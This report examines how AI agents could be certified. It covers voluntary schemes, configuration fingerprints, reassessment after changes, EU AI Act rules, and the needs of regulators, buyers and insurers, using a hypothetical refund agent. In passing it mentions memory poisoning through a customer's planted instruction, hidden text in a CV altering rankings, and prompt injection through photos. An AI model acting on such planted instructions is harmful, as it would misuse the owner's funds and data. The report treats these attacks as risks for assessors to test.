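Anyone can publish criteria and award a label for meeting them. CertifyAI, for example, issues a public *EU AI Act Compliant* certificate with a QR code. The applicant answers ten questions, uploads evidence and undergoes automated tests, and a reviewer then decides whether the agent passes. No step involves an outside accreditor.

Future Proof Intelligence's *European AI Agent Certification Standard* (2026) is more detailed. It scores agents from 0 to 10 in seven areas, and goes beyond one-off declarations on the grounds that agents' behaviour keeps changing. It calls for useful evidence, including red-team reports, permission settings and a measured limit on the harm each tool could do. The publisher also promises that nobody can pay to change a score, and that two assessors with the same evidence should score within one point of each other in each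 area, but these are only promises. Version 2.0 replaced version 1.0 after a week, which suggests the standard is not yet settled. The titles of both schemes refer to Europe or its AI law, but this gives their labels no official standing.

### Does any scheme rely on configuration alone?

None of these schemes certifies an agent solely from its configuration. The first level of STAR for AI comes closest to doing without runs, but it relies on a company's own answers about its controls and is not an independent certificate. The others add evidence of different kinds, and they would treat the refund agent's $10,000 daily cap differently:

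| Scheme | What it adds to configuration | How it might treat the $10,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Evidence of how the organisation manages AI | Check that the shop has a process for setting and reviewing limits |
| STAR for AI | Public answers, and a management-system certificate at the second level | Let the shop describe its limits |
| AIUC-1 | An audit, adversarial tests and quarterly retests | Examine the cap as a safeguard, if the vendor includes the payment tool |
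| Trust Certificate | Generated scenarios and a pass rate | Test it, if the envelope includes the cap |

None of these certificates would assure a buyer that an assessor had confirmed the figure at the payment server. AIUC-1 and the Trust Certificate also combine limits and test results in a single verdict, although only a cap enforced by software holds against every attack. The shop could ask an assessor to certify the cap separately, using the payment server's settings as evidence, but none of these schemes appears to offer such a certificate.

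## When a change to the agent ends the certificate

Suppose an assessor certifies the refund agent in March. By June the shop has reworded the instructions, the model's developer has released an update, and the agent has saved notes on thousands more complaints. Whether the certificate still applies depends partly on what the assessor certified.

### Model, configuration, product or deployment

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a report on how to identify agents, distinguish the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority a person has delegated to it. They warn that confusing these leads to mismatched solutions. A certificate could cover any of four similar things:

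- A model is a set of trained weights, which stays the same until its developer retrains it.
- A configuration is one exact set of settings, so any edit produces a different one.
- A product is what a vendor sells under one name, often in several configurations.
- A deployment is one configuration running in one place, with its own payment server, staff and customers.

The refund agent's $10,000 daily cap is specific to each deployment because it depends on limits in the shop's payment server. If a vendor sold the same agent to twelve shops, one shop's certificate would not show that the other eleven had the cap.

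In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) proposes a test for whether evidence about one system applies to another. Two systems count as the same at a given time if they have the same purpose, the same requirements for working properly and the same measured performance against them. Two shops' agents with identical files could fail this test if one shop sold mostly furniture and its agent made more mistakes.

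### Changes that the files do and don't show

| Change after the assessment | Would a comparison of configuration files show it? |
|---|---|
| The shop edits an instruction | Yes |
| The developer updates the model | Yes, if the files name a dated release and the shop moves to a new one. No, if they use a general name that the developer redirects to the latest release |
| A tool's code changes behind the same name | Only if the assessor recorded the code, which may be impossible for a tool on a supplier's server |
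| The agent's memory grows | No, unless the assessor keeps copies of the memory |
| New kinds of customer or order arrive | No |
| Another system starts sending the agent different data | No |

The last row can matter even when nobody has changed the agent. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives an example from a hospital. One AI system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's vendor recalibrates it, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system may now receive ratings outside the range its developer tested, so it may perform worse. The refund agent would have a similar problem if a courier started recording parcels as delivered when they reached a collection point, because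 the agent counts the 30 days from the recorded delivery date.

### Tying the certificate to a version

A certifier can tie a certificate to one configuration with a cryptographic fingerprint, which is a hash of everything the assessor examined. The procedure has four steps:

1. The assessor lists the components and computes a hash of each one.
2. The assessor computes a hash of the whole list, which becomes the fingerprint.
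3. The certifier signs the fingerprint with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who issued it and that nobody has altered it.
4. Software computes the fingerprint again from the live system and compares the two.

For the refund agent, the list might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

```
instructions        7c1e...
tool descriptions   b05a...
orders-server code  e9d2...
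permissions         41f8...
approval rules      a6c3...
logging settings    0d97...
model               release name only
```

If the model runs on the developer's computers, the shop cannot hash it and has to trust the release name the developer reports. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, doesn't solve this problem because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, it gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes.

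The comparison in step 4 also has to use the live settings. If the software reads the copy in the shop's code repository, the fingerprint will still match after someone raises a limit in the payment provider's control panel.

A fingerprint shows that something has changed but not how much. Correcting a comma changes the fingerprint as completely as removing the payment limit would. The certifier therefore also needs a structured comparison, like the one Dutta and Moharir tested on their inventories, to identify what changed. They suggest running the comparison before each release and keeping the old inventories, so that investigators can find out what the agent was permitted to do at the time of an incident.

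A matching fingerprint proves only that the listed components are the ones the assessor examined, not that the agent behaves as it did in March. Otsuka and colleagues note that confirming an agent's identity does not establish how it will act, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. The list also omits the refund agent's memory. If a customer planted a false instruction in the agent's notes in May, the fingerprint would still match in June while the agent acted on that instruction.

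### Four changes to the refund agent

Suppose the refund agent's certificate contains both limits and test results. Under the limits, the agent can refund at most $10,000 a day, with at most $5,000 of that refunded without an employee's approval, and can email only the customer who complained. The test results include an estimate that 1.6% of the agent's decisions were wrong, and a record of 300 attacks, none of which succeeded.

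| Change | Effect on the stated limits | Effect on the test results | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop corrects a misspelled word in the instructions | None | Very probably none | Nothing |
| The shop raises the approval threshold from $100 to $150 | $5,000 becomes $7,500 | None | The preflight check |
| The shop installs an email tool that can write to any address | The limit on emails no longer holds | They don't cover the new tool | The preflight check, then behavioural tests |
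| The shop moves to a new model version | None | They describe the old model | Behavioural tests |

For the spelling correction, the certifier only has to confirm what changed and sign the new fingerprint. This exemption should be narrow, because small edits can matter a great deal. In Chen's experiment, adding one detail to a rule greatly changed how the agents behaved. If the shop changed "ask if unclear" to "decide if unclear", the certifier should repeat the behavioural tests.

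The higher threshold changes a figure on the certificate, which an assessor can recalculate from the settings (50 × $150). New runs are unnecessary if the instructions don't mention the threshold, because the model already decides whether to request refunds between $100 and $150. However, employees will no longer check these requests. If the shop has logged approvals, it can look up how often employees rejected such requests, which gives a rough estimate of the mistakes that will go through.

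The new email tool needs a preflight check first, then red teaming. The check might lead the shop to restrict the tool to the complaining customer's address, which would restore the old limit and leave less to test. The red team would then concentrate on the tool's other new features, such as attachments.

With the new model, the preflight check would find one changed line. The $10,000 cap still holds because it never depended on the model. The shop needs a new estimate of wrong decisions and new red-team results, because the old ones were specific to the previous model, even if the developer reports that the new version is safer overall. A certificate that listed its limits and test results separately could keep the limits in force while the tests are repeated.

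### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a test for when a change requires a new assessment. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The refund agent probably isn't one of them, but the test could serve as a model for a voluntary certificate.

Article 3(23), which Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents under EU Law*, examine in detail, defines a "substantial modification". A change made after the system goes on the market or into use is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

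- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.
- It affects the system's compliance with those requirements, or it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the current user will continue to use the system. The European Commission's *Article 43* page also describes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves both provisions unchanged.

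The explanatory text seems stricter than the definition, which covers only changes that affect compliance. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, a new assessment is appropriate whenever a change, such as a new operating system, "may affect" compliance. A provider may have to run tests to find out whether a change actually does.

CERRE describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to consider employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes are probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the system's legal provider. It is less clear whether a modification is substantial if the retailer lowers the score needed for the shortlist using the vendor's controls, or if the vendor replaces the underlying model. The answer depends largely on which changes the initial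 assessment anticipated. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly in that assessment, although each change they include also has to be assessed.

Even a substantial modification does not necessarily require a full reassessment. CERRE cites the Commission's guide to EU product rules, under which a manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect. That would support not retesting the refund agent's cap when only the model changes.

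### Can drift count as planned?

Drift is a gradual change in behaviour that nobody deliberately makes, such as when an agent finds new ways to combine its tools or its memory slowly alters how it works. Nannini and colleagues distinguish it from two kinds of adaptation that are easier to classify. Choosing among documented tools, or using information from the current conversation, is not a substantial modification if the provider anticipated and tested it. Retraining on data from live use may be a substantial modification if the provider did not anticipate and test it.

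They argued in April 2026 that if nobody can trace the drift, the provider cannot show that the system is still within the limits of its assessment, so a high-risk agent of this kind cannot lawfully go on the EU market. They called this the current legal position, but the EU has since postponed the relevant duties for most stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, a date the law firm Arthur Cox also gives. The argument may still be right about what the law will require after that.

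CERRE is more permissive. It would exempt routine changes and accept changes from continued learning if the provider anticipated them and they stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. Ferrario doubts that this can work as a list of permitted changes, because a provider cannot foresee every change, especially for systems built on generative AI.

These positions are closer than they look, because a provider doesn't have to predict each change if it can set a boundary in advance and detect when the agent crosses it. For example, the shop's plan could allow the refund agent's notes to grow, provided that wrong decisions stay below an agreed rate. A plan that said only "the agent will learn from experience" would determine nothing in advance, so the exception probably wouldn't cover it.

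Nannini and colleagues say detection would involve taking regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and setting thresholds that trigger a review. Without the snapshots, they say, a provider cannot tell a real shift from ordinary variation between runs.

### Reassessing when a score crosses a boundary

Ferrario proposes combining measures such as accuracy, safety and fairness into one level of trustworthiness, for example high, medium or low. A drop to a lower level would prompt the provider to consider a new assessment, but small changes within a level would not. He argues that a separate trigger for each measure would raise too many alarms.

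Watching only one measure can also miss a problem. In his example, a hospital's triage system goes through a month of overnight retraining. Its accuracy stays stable, but its explanations become useless to doctors.

A combined score has the opposite weakness, because an improvement in one measure can hide a decline in another. Suppose the refund agent makes the right decision 95% of the time and keeps other customers' data out of 99% of its replies, for an average of 97%. If these figures changed to 99% and 96%, the average would rise to 97.5%, even though four times as many replies would leak data. A certifier using such a score should therefore set a separate limit for each serious harm.

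Chance also affects whether an agent appears to cross a measured boundary. Suppose the boundary is 2% wrong decisions and an auditor reads 200 random runs each month. An agent whose true rate stays at 1.6% would exceed 2% in the sample in about 22% of months, which gives a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the true rate doubled to 3.2%, the sample would still be at or below 2% in about 23% of months. Reading more runs reduces both errors but takes more work.

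### Expiry dates, triggers and continuous checks

| Rule | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | A full reassessment on each date, even if nothing has changed | The certificate stays in force after a change until the date arrives |
| Reassessment after a change | Depends on how often the agent changes | Nobody notices the change, or the owner avoids making it |
| Continuous checking | Software that reads the live system, and people to review runs and alarms | False alarms, harms too rare to measure, and alarms that nobody acts on |

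If a one-year certificate ended only on a fixed date, and the shop changed its agent once at a random point in the year, then for an average of six months the certificate would describe an agent the shop no longer used. An expiry date is still useful for changes that don't appear in any file, such as new customers or new methods of attack.

Requiring reassessment after a change can discourage good changes. If a supplier fixed a security hole in the order-lookup package and installing the fix suspended the certificate, the shop would have a reason to keep the faulty version. A standard could let the shop install urgent fixes immediately if it repeated the preflight check within a few days.

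Owners could also divide a large change into small ones. Ten increases of $10 would double the refund agent's approval threshold, though each might look too minor to report. CERRE suggests that regulators could require a periodic check of whether small updates together amount to a substantial modification, but notes that this would add to providers' costs. For a certificate, the check should compare the current agent with the version the assessor examined rather than with the previous version.

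The rules work better together. Software could compare fingerprints every day, and any mismatch could trigger a new preflight check. A new model, a new capability or a changed rule in the instructions could trigger behavioural tests as well. An annual expiry date would cover what the triggers miss.

In this scheme, preflight assessment has a clear advantage over the other methods because it takes the least work to repeat. If the shop changes its configuration twice a week, or about 100 times a year, reading 290 traces after each change at five minutes a trace would take about 2,400 hours a year, more than one full-time job. A scanner could check the files after every change, and a person would need to review only the differences. Red teaming would take more work than scanning but less than reading the traces, since the shop can reuse the test environment but still has to run the attacks and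 check the results.

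## What regulators would need

A preflight assessment takes little work to repeat, which would appeal to a regulator overseeing thousands of agents. How much evidence the regulator should demand depends on the assessment's legal effect.

### Four legal effects

Suppose an assessor reports that the refund agent cannot refund more than $10,000 a day. The law could give the report any of four effects:

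| Legal effect | What it means for the shop | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Required documentation | The shop has to produce the report and keep it for the authorities | An accurate record of the settings |
| Evidence of compliance | The shop can use the report to argue that it met a legal duty | A method that the authorities can check |
| Presumption of conformity | If the agent meets a recognised standard, the authorities accept that it meets the law unless they can show otherwise | A standard that covers the legal duty, with tests for any claim about behaviour |
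| Defence in court | The report defeats or weakens a claim by someone the agent harmed | Evidence that agents that pass do less harm |

The evidence must be stronger for each successive row of the table because mistakes do more harm. An inspector who doubts a required document can set it aside and examine the agent. But if the report serves as a defence in court, an assessor's mistake can leave an injured person without compensation, even though that person had no say in choosing the assessor.

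A law could give legal effect to particular claims on a certificate rather than to the whole certificate, because different claims need different evidence. If the assessor has checked the payment server, the authorities could reasonably presume that the $10,000 cap holds. A claim that the agent rarely refuses valid refunds would count as evidence only if it were backed by results from running the agent.

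### A hiring agent under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. In Nannini and colleagues' classification, a customer-service agent that processes refunds mainly has to meet transparency rules, unless it feeds into credit or insurance decisions. An agent that screens CVs, ranks applicants, books interviews and drafts rejection emails is high-risk, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use.

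Suppose a vendor sells the shop such a hiring agent. The vendor is the "provider" and has most of the duties, while the shop is the "deployer". Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The regulation gives delays in standards and in national arrangements for assessment as reasons for the changes.

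Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A vendor that launched its hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for some time.

For agents that do have to comply, a configuration can help document each of the main duties, but none of them can be met without tests:

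| Duty | What the configuration can document | What needs tests | Draft standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | What the agent can reach and what harm it could do | How often the harm occurs, and how far safeguards reduce it | prEN 18228 |
| Records (Article 12) | Which events the software should log | Whether logs from actual runs are complete | prEN 18229-1 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | That a recruiter must approve each rejection and can stop the agent | Whether recruiters notice and overrule bad rankings | prEN 18229-1 |
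| Accuracy (Article 15) | The model version and the accuracy the vendor declares | How often the agent ranks applicants wrongly, and which applicants | prEN 18229-2 |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | That software outside the model limits the agent's access | Whether hidden text in a CV can change a ranking | prEN 18282 |

The configuration is most useful for assessing record-keeping and cybersecurity, but an assessor can learn almost nothing from it about accuracy. The Act's required documentation also includes signed and dated test reports, so the vendor couldn't submit the configuration alone.

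Testing can also reveal faults that documents don't show. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) used a catalogue of questions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer to assess a system that recognises emotions in faces. Their first data contained too little information about age and race to check whether the system was fair. After they obtained better data, their tests exposed further shortcomings in the documentation, the testing procedures and the consistency of the system's performance.

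The improved system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness, but the researchers examined only those two of the catalogue's six subjects and were judging their own work. They conclude that the catalogue is useful preparation but cannot replace the EU's own standards, and they make a similar point about ISO/IEC 42001.

The vendor may need help from its suppliers to produce the documentation. If another company supplies the agent's model or tools, the Act requires a written agreement on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. This rule doesn't cover people who publish tools under a free and open-source licence. A hiring agent that uses open-source MCP servers may therefore have parts that nobody has a duty to explain to the vendor.

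### When a provider can assess itself

Under Article 43 of the Act, the hiring agent's vendor assesses its own compliance without needing an outside assessor. Providers of most listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, follow this procedure, which is called internal control. The vendor checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, confirms that it developed the agent as the documentation describes, and then signs a declaration of conformity. This is a supplier's declaration, so the Act alone will not produce independent certificates for hiring agents.

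Two groups of systems may need an outside assessor, which the Act calls a notified body:

- Biometric systems, such as those that identify people from their faces at a distance, need one unless the provider has fully applied recognised standards that cover the Act's requirements.
- AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the law for that product. If that law lets manufacturers assess themselves when they apply recognised standards, they can still do so, but only if they also apply standards or official specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

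Under the amended Act, adding a high-risk AI component to a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body.

Besides reading the provider's documents, a notified body can ask for more evidence or further tests, and it can run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. That makes assessment by a notified body a better model for agent certification than internal control.

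Each notified body may assess only the types of system for which a national authority has designated it, and the amended Act lists these types by code. The last code covers emerging technologies that have no code of their own, and lists "Agentic AI" as an example. Another code covers generative AI, which most agents use, so it isn't obvious which code an assessor of agents would need. Bodies that already assess regulated products can assess the AI in them for now if they have passed certain checks, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

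A high-risk AI system can also meet the AI Act's cybersecurity duty by meeting the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital components. This applies only to the extent that the declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers that duty. A regulator should therefore check that the evidence behind the declaration covers attacks specific to agents, such as prompt injection.

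### One recognised standard so far

A presumption of conformity depends on a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing harmonised standards for high-risk AI. According to the Commission's request for these standards, the presumption applies only to the requirements that a standard covers.

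The quality management standard, EN 18286:2026 (prEN 18286 in draft), was the first to be completed. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a way to demonstrate conformity with Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.

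EN 18286 covers how a vendor designs, documents and maintains its AI systems. A vendor that follows the standard can more easily show that it has procedures for testing its hiring agent, but following it creates no presumption that the agent ranks applicants accurately or resists attack.

The standards for those subjects were still working drafts when Nannini and colleagues examined their status in January 2026, and CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish them by the end of the year. None appears to have been listed in the Official Journal yet. Until they are, or the Commission adopts official specifications instead, providers cannot use the self-assessment routes that depend on standards covering all the requirements for high-risk systems.

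These standards will help determine what counts as compliance, so how they are written matters. In November, the European Ombudsman called for more openness in the process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A regulator that gives a private standard legal effect should be able to explain who wrote it and how they settled disagreements.

### Singapore and the United States

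The main requirements of the EU's law don't mention agents by name. Singapore and the United States have started work specifically on agents, but none of it is binding.

In its January 2026 framework for agentic AI, Singapore's IMDA asks developers to give each agent only the tools it needs and to enforce that limit through authentication and authorisation. It also asks organisations to give each agent an identity so that they can track its behaviour and establish who is accountable for it. An assessor could check much of this from the agent's configuration.

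Casper and Mindermann (2026) led *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles, two of which are directly relevant to preflight assessment.

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent should have only the permissions its current task requires, so its permissions should change as the task changes. For example, the refund agent would gain access to a customer's order when that customer complained and lose it when the case closed. A preflight assessor could find the mechanism meant to do this, but someone would have to run the agent through several cases to confirm that it loses access.

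Under the principle of validated deployment, release criteria should depend on the agent's autonomy, its capabilities and the sensitivity of its work. Outside evaluators should check these criteria by testing the agent in realistic, changing conditions. The companion report also recommends continued reassessment rather than a single approval before launch. By this principle, a configuration check could be only part of the case for releasing an agent.

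Casper and Mindermann describe the companion report's findings as exploratory and say least privilege is "not yet an enforceable regulation". They also report that guidance from China's internet regulator calls for a central platform for looking up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certification. Such a register would help a buyer check whether a certificate was genuine, but its reliability would depend on the accuracy of the declarations in it.

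*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) reports that in the US, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Related NIST work concerns how agents identify themselves and prove what they may do. Kroehl, whose company sells identity technology for agents, cites a NIST concept paper on the problem that companies often give agents generic accounts with no identity of their own. If the refund agent shared an account with the shop's accounting software, an assessor could not tell from the payment server's records which one had paid a refund.

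| Work | What it asks for before deployment | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework | Only the tools each agent needs, with enforced limits and an identity for each agent | No |
| Singapore Consensus companion report | Permissions limited to the current task, release criteria and outside testing | No |
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | No fixed requirements so far, since its purpose is to develop standards | No |

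Voluntary guidance can still gain some force if governments rely on it. Trout and colleagues recommend that governments recognise effective private standards in regulatory guidance or public contract requirements. A city could then refuse to buy an agent that lacked a particular certificate, although companies could sell it to others.

### State laws on model developers

New York, California and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but these regulate the large companies that develop the most capable models. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the payments news site The Paypers, the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California already requires published frameworks, and incident reports within 15 days.

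None of these laws certifies the refund agent, even if it runs on a regulated developer's model. The developer's safety framework might describe how it tests its models for dangerous abilities, but it would not show that the shop had forgotten to set a refund limit.

Illinois is the most useful example for certification. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Under such a rule, a developer cannot rely only on its own account of its safety work.

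A similar rule for agents would need to define "independent" carefully, as Article 31 of the EU AI Act does for notified bodies. These bodies must be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither they nor their assessment staff may help design or market high-risk systems, or do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement. Under a rule like this, a firm could not advise the shop on fixing the refund agent's permissions and then certify the result.

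### Should approval protect a company in court?

Some proposals would give private assessors a larger role. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark suggest that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy oversight from one of them. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a similar system in which developers certified by a state-designated body would have a defence against some injury claims. Supporters often call these bodies independent verification organisations.

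Part of the case for specialist bodies is that they can update their tests in weeks, while a legislature may take years to change a law. They can probably also pay more for technical staff than a government agency can. Legal protection would give companies a reason to accept demanding checks. At present, a shop that spends $50,000 on testing its agent cannot be sure that a court will give it any credit.

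One objection is that companies would choose the most lenient verifier. The government could limit this by licensing verifiers, comparing the harm done by the agents each one approved, and withdrawing licences from the verifiers with the worst records.

A weak or outdated standard that still gives protection is harder to deal with. Suppose 1,000 agents apply for approval and 100 of them are unsafe. If the verifier passes 95% of the safe agents and 30% of the unsafe ones, it approves 855 safe agents and 30 unsafe ones. Only 3.4% of approved agents are unsafe, compared with 10% of applicants. Approval is therefore useful information, but it gives the owners of the 30 unsafe agents the same protection as the owners of the 855 safe ones.

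Now suppose attackers discover a method that the standard doesn't test for, and 80 of the 100 unsafe agents pass. The share of approved agents that are unsafe rises to 8.6%, so approval hardly distinguishes safe agents from unsafe ones. The legal protection stays the same until someone changes the standard.

Nannini and colleagues report that security researchers published detailed lists of attacks on agents after the drafting cycle for the EU's AI cybersecurity standard, and that the January drafts did not reflect them. If the final standard also omits those attacks, an agent could receive the presumption of conformity and still be vulnerable to them.

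A law could reduce the danger by making the protection expire quickly, denying it to owners who knew about a fault, and letting an injured person present evidence that the agent was unsafe. It could also limit the protection to what the assessor established. A court might accept a certificate as proof that the refund agent had a $10,000 cap, but still decide whether the shop had taken reasonable care with customers' data. This narrower protection seems justified for limits that software enforces. A general defence has little basis yet, because nobody has shown that certified agents do less harm.

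### Seven tests for a regulator

Before giving legal effect to any assessment of agents, a regulator could apply these tests:

| Test | What the regulator should look for | How far a preflight assessment meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Defined scope | The certificate names the configuration, the deployment and each claim | Fully, if the assessor records them |
| Repeatable method | Different assessors reach the same verdict | Well for fixed rules, poorly for judgements about whether an agent needs a permission |
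| Evidence that it reduces harm | Agents that pass cause fewer incidents than similar agents that fail | No evidence yet |
| Accredited assessors | A separate authority has checked their competence and independence | Depends on accreditation, which is still undeveloped for agents |
| Access to the running system | The assessor can read live settings and test the agent | Partly, since the assessor may read live settings but doesn't run the agent |
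| Incident reporting | Owners must report serious failures to the certifier and regulator | Not met by the assessment itself, though it can check that the log would support a report |
| Power to withdraw | Someone can suspend the certificate quickly | Not met by the assessment itself, though repeated checks can reveal when to suspend |

A defined scope and a repeatable method may be enough if a preflight assessment serves only as required documentation. If it creates a presumption of conformity, regulators would also need accredited assessors, access to the running system and the power to withdraw certification. An assessment that can be used as a defence in court should meet all seven conditions.

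Evidence that certification reduces harm will be the hardest to obtain. Suppose 2% of uncertified agents cause a serious incident each year and certification halves the rate. A study would need about 2,300 certified agents and as many uncertified ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. It would also have to account for careful owners being more likely to seek certification, since their agents might have caused fewer incidents anyway.

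Such a study would need reliable incident reports. Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents, similar to the US rules for cyberattacks on listed companies. They also suggest a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST, modelled on NASA's system for reporting aviation safety problems. The database could collect near misses that owners might not otherwise disclose, such as a large wrongful refund that an employee stopped in time. But a regulator comparing certified and uncertified agents would need mandatory reports, because owners of certified agents might report incidents more or less readily than others if reporting were voluntary.

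The power to withdraw also depends on who made the assessment. Under the EU AI Act, a notified body that finds a system no longer meets the requirements must restrict, suspend or withdraw its certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem in time. The hiring agent's vendor assesses itself, so there is no certificate to withdraw. The authorities would have to order the vendor to correct the agent or take it off the market.

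## What buyers and insurers would need

A buyer can refuse to buy an agent or set conditions in the contract, so it doesn't need a regulator's power to withdraw a certificate. An insurer can refuse to cover it or charge more. Both need to know whether the certificate describes the agent they would be relying on, and the insurer must also set a price.

### The vendor's agent and the buyer's agent

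Suppose the online shop buys its refund agent from a vendor that has a certificate for its standard product. The assessor examined a version that looked up one customer's order at a time and drafted refunds for an employee to pay. The shop gives its copy a database login that can read every order, connects it to the payment server and adds an email tool. The certificate is still accurate for the standard product, but the shop's agent can now do things the assessor never examined.

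The shop should therefore compare the certificate with its own installation, item by item. The details here are invented:

| What to match | Vendor's certificate | Shop's installation | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Release 4.1 | Release 4.3, with a newer model | Ask for test results on 4.3 |
| Scope | Order lookup and draft refunds | Payment and email tools as well | Assess the added tools and permissions |
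| Exclusions | Attacks hidden in images | Customers send photos of damage | Test attacks through photos |
| Test date | March | Purchase in November | Ask for the latest retest |
| Assessor | A firm the vendor chose | No contact with that firm | Check who accredited it and whether it also advised the vendor |
| Duty to report changes | Vendor must tell the certifier | Nobody has to tell the shop | Add a duty to the contract |

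*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* says that a certificate with a vague scope, such as "the agent", usually won't cover what the buyer uses. It also advises buyers to check for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering the vendor's management of AI.

If the shop keeps the certified model and instructions, the vendor's tests are still some evidence of how the agent responds to customers, so the shop does not have to repeat all the vendor's work. But the shop sets its own permissions, so it needs its own preflight assessment, followed by red teaming of whatever it added. This should be fairly easy to arrange because the shop has access to its settings.

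The contract can deal with later changes. For example, it could require the vendor to:

- supply an inventory of the agent's components and its latest test results
- give 30 days' notice before changing the model, instructions or tools, except for urgent security fixes
- keep logs that include approvals, and let the shop's assessor read them
- tell the shop within two days if the certifier suspends the certificate

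The shop also needs a remedy, such as the right to stay on the old version or leave without a penalty. Otherwise it could learn of a bad change and still have to accept it.

### What public buyers accept

A small business may not be able to negotiate such terms with a large vendor. Governments buy enough to insist on them, and smaller buyers could then copy the wording. However, public buyers do not seem to have agreed on clauses for agents. The EU's model clauses for public purchases of AI turn duties such as documentation, record-keeping and human oversight into contract terms, but they cover AI in general.

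The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is a more developed example from ordinary IT security. The government requires suppliers to hold a certificate for some contracts, such as those involving citizens' personal data. At the basic level, a company answers questions about five kinds of control, including firewalls and software updates, and a certification body reviews the answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's systems. Both certificates last a year.

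A scheme for agents could copy this structure. At the basic level, the owner would answer questions about permissions, version pinning, logging and approvals. At the higher level, an assessor would read the live settings, send the payment server a request above its limit and run a fixed set of attacks. A public buyer might accept the basic level for an agent that only looks up opening hours, but it should require the higher level for an agent that pays refunds.

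### What an underwriter would ask

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout and colleagues, July 2026) describes how underwriters could decide whether to insure AI agents and on what terms. It lists four authors at AIUC, including the lead author, although a disclaimer counts three. Other authors come from insurers, AI developers and universities. The paper recommends frequent testing against a standard that changes quickly, which is what AIUC offers. The authors disclose this conflict of interest and list the disadvantages of AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, but readers should still judge the recommendation by its arguments.

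Configuration evidence has a use at each stage of insurance:

| Stage | What the configuration can contribute | What else the insurer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risks | The agent's tools, permissions and autonomy | Test results, past incidents and information about staff |
| Pricing | Caps on losses and safeguards that earn a discount | The failure rate and how much the shop uses the agent |
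| Monitoring | Changes to the model, tools or filters | Repeated tests and usage data |
| Claims | What the agent was allowed to do | Traces of the incident |

When choosing risks, Trout and colleagues would ask whether the agent deals with customers, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how open-ended its work is and whether it works with other agents. They would also ask about access controls, filters, rate limits and the ability to return to an earlier version. An assessor could answer many of these questions from the configuration.

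An underwriter would also want to know who manages the risk, what powers that person has, whether they can explain safeguards such as the rule of two, and how often employees overrule the agent. A configuration might name the person responsible, but it would not show whether that person does the job well.

Insurers usually ask such questions on a form. Trout and colleagues find these questionnaires too slow and rigid for agents, because they record yes-or-no answers once a year. Applicants also answer incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose. The shop could honestly answer yes when asked whether a person approves payments, because an employee must approve refunds above $100. The underwriter might not realise that the agent can pay ten refunds of $60 without approval.

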